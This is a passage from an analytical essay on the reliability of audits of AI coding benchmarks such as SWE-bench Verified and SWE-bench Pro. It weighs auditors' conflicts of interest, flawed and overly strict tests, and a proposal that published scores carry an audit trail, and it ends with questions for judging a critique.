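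Many of the auditors had something to gain. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* promotes the company's judging model and warns readers that their own backlog has the same flaw "at a higher rate". OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks it audits. An article on the Chinese news site Sina, *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), accuses OpenAI in its headline of disowning SWE-bench Pro as soon as a rival model, Grok 4.5, overtook OpenAI's.

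An audit's timing doesn't make its findings false. A test that demands two spaces where the description asks for one is faulty no matter who reports it. OpenAI also had to withdraw its own recommendation, and Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark weeks earlier. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University, who have no rival benchmark in the comparison, found strict tests in a similar share of tasks.

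Auditors' interests are more likely to affect which errors they look for than how accurately they report them. A company whose model scores badly has a reason to look for tests that reject good work, while a company whose rival is in first place has a reason to look for copying. Both may report their findings accurately and still mislead readers, because neither looked for errors that favoured its own side. Agreement between auditors with opposing interests is therefore stronger evidence than a precise percentage from one audit.

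### What the critics can reply

The strongest defence of these audits is that a flaw can make a claim unsafe even if nobody has measured it exactly. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9%, which left about 96 tasks unsolved, and the audit found 82 flawed tasks. Even if the 362 tasks it didn't examine were all sound, nobody could safely assume that most of the remaining failures showed the limits of the models. Nor could anyone safely conclude that one agent was better than another because it scored two points higher.

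Critics can also point out that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. A developer who says that a score shows software engineering ability needs evidence for that claim, and a critic who finds a gap in the evidence doesn't have to prove that the agent is bad. Berndt and colleagues make this kind of argument when they identify threats to validity in coding benchmarks and ask for evidence, for example that scores predict related outcomes.

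Opposite errors can still do harm even if they cancel in the total. For TRAE, the stronger tests reject 83 passes and the looser ones accept 45 failures. The net change is 38 tasks, but the two studies contradict 128 of the 500 verdicts, about a quarter. A developer who reads the failures to see what to improve, or who trains a model on the verdicts, has to deal with all 128.

These replies are persuasive, but they support only limited conclusions. OpenAI went further than that when it concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. It had shown that models remembered some fixes and that many hard tasks were faulty, but not how much of the recent improvement came from either, and some of it may have been real. METR is more careful in its study of maintainers. It says it isn't arguing against using benchmarks to compare models,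 and it advises forecasters to treat them as one piece of evidence.

### An audit trail for scores and critiques

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule that would make many of these disputes easier to settle: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The article, from November 2026, is due to appear in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of:

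- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the operators did to prevent leaked answers;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that the announcement included no results for other companies' models and no information about what the test contained or how OpenAI had checked it. With a public benchmark, outsiders can at least examine the test and find its faults.

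An audit trail that publicly lists the details hidden tests require would help the next generation of models pass those tests, so operators might have to share parts of it only with outside auditors. The second score is also hard to interpret, because the cleaner tasks may be easier. And documenting an audit doesn't ensure that it was thorough. SWE-bench Verified came with an account of how three people had reviewed every task, but it still contained dozens of flawed ones.

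Critics should publish the same kind of record. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI released its findings on both benchmarks without its labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Aggarwal and Hu objected to the same SWE-bench Pro tasks as OpenAI, or rerank the agents without the tasks OpenAI rejected. Aggarwal and Hu published their code and data, and Yu and colleagues published their strengthened tests, so others can dispute their verdicts one by one.

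Someone reading a new critique of a benchmark can ask:

- How did the auditors choose the tasks or runs, and how many did they leave unchecked?
- Did they look for errors that raise scores as well as errors that lower them?
- How often does their method call a sound task broken?
- Is the headline percentage a share of tasks, attempts, passes or failures?
- Does the correction change the order of the agents by more than a second run would?
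- If the critique relies on a lower score from another test, what else differs between the two?
- What do the auditors gain from the result, and can someone with the opposite interest check it?
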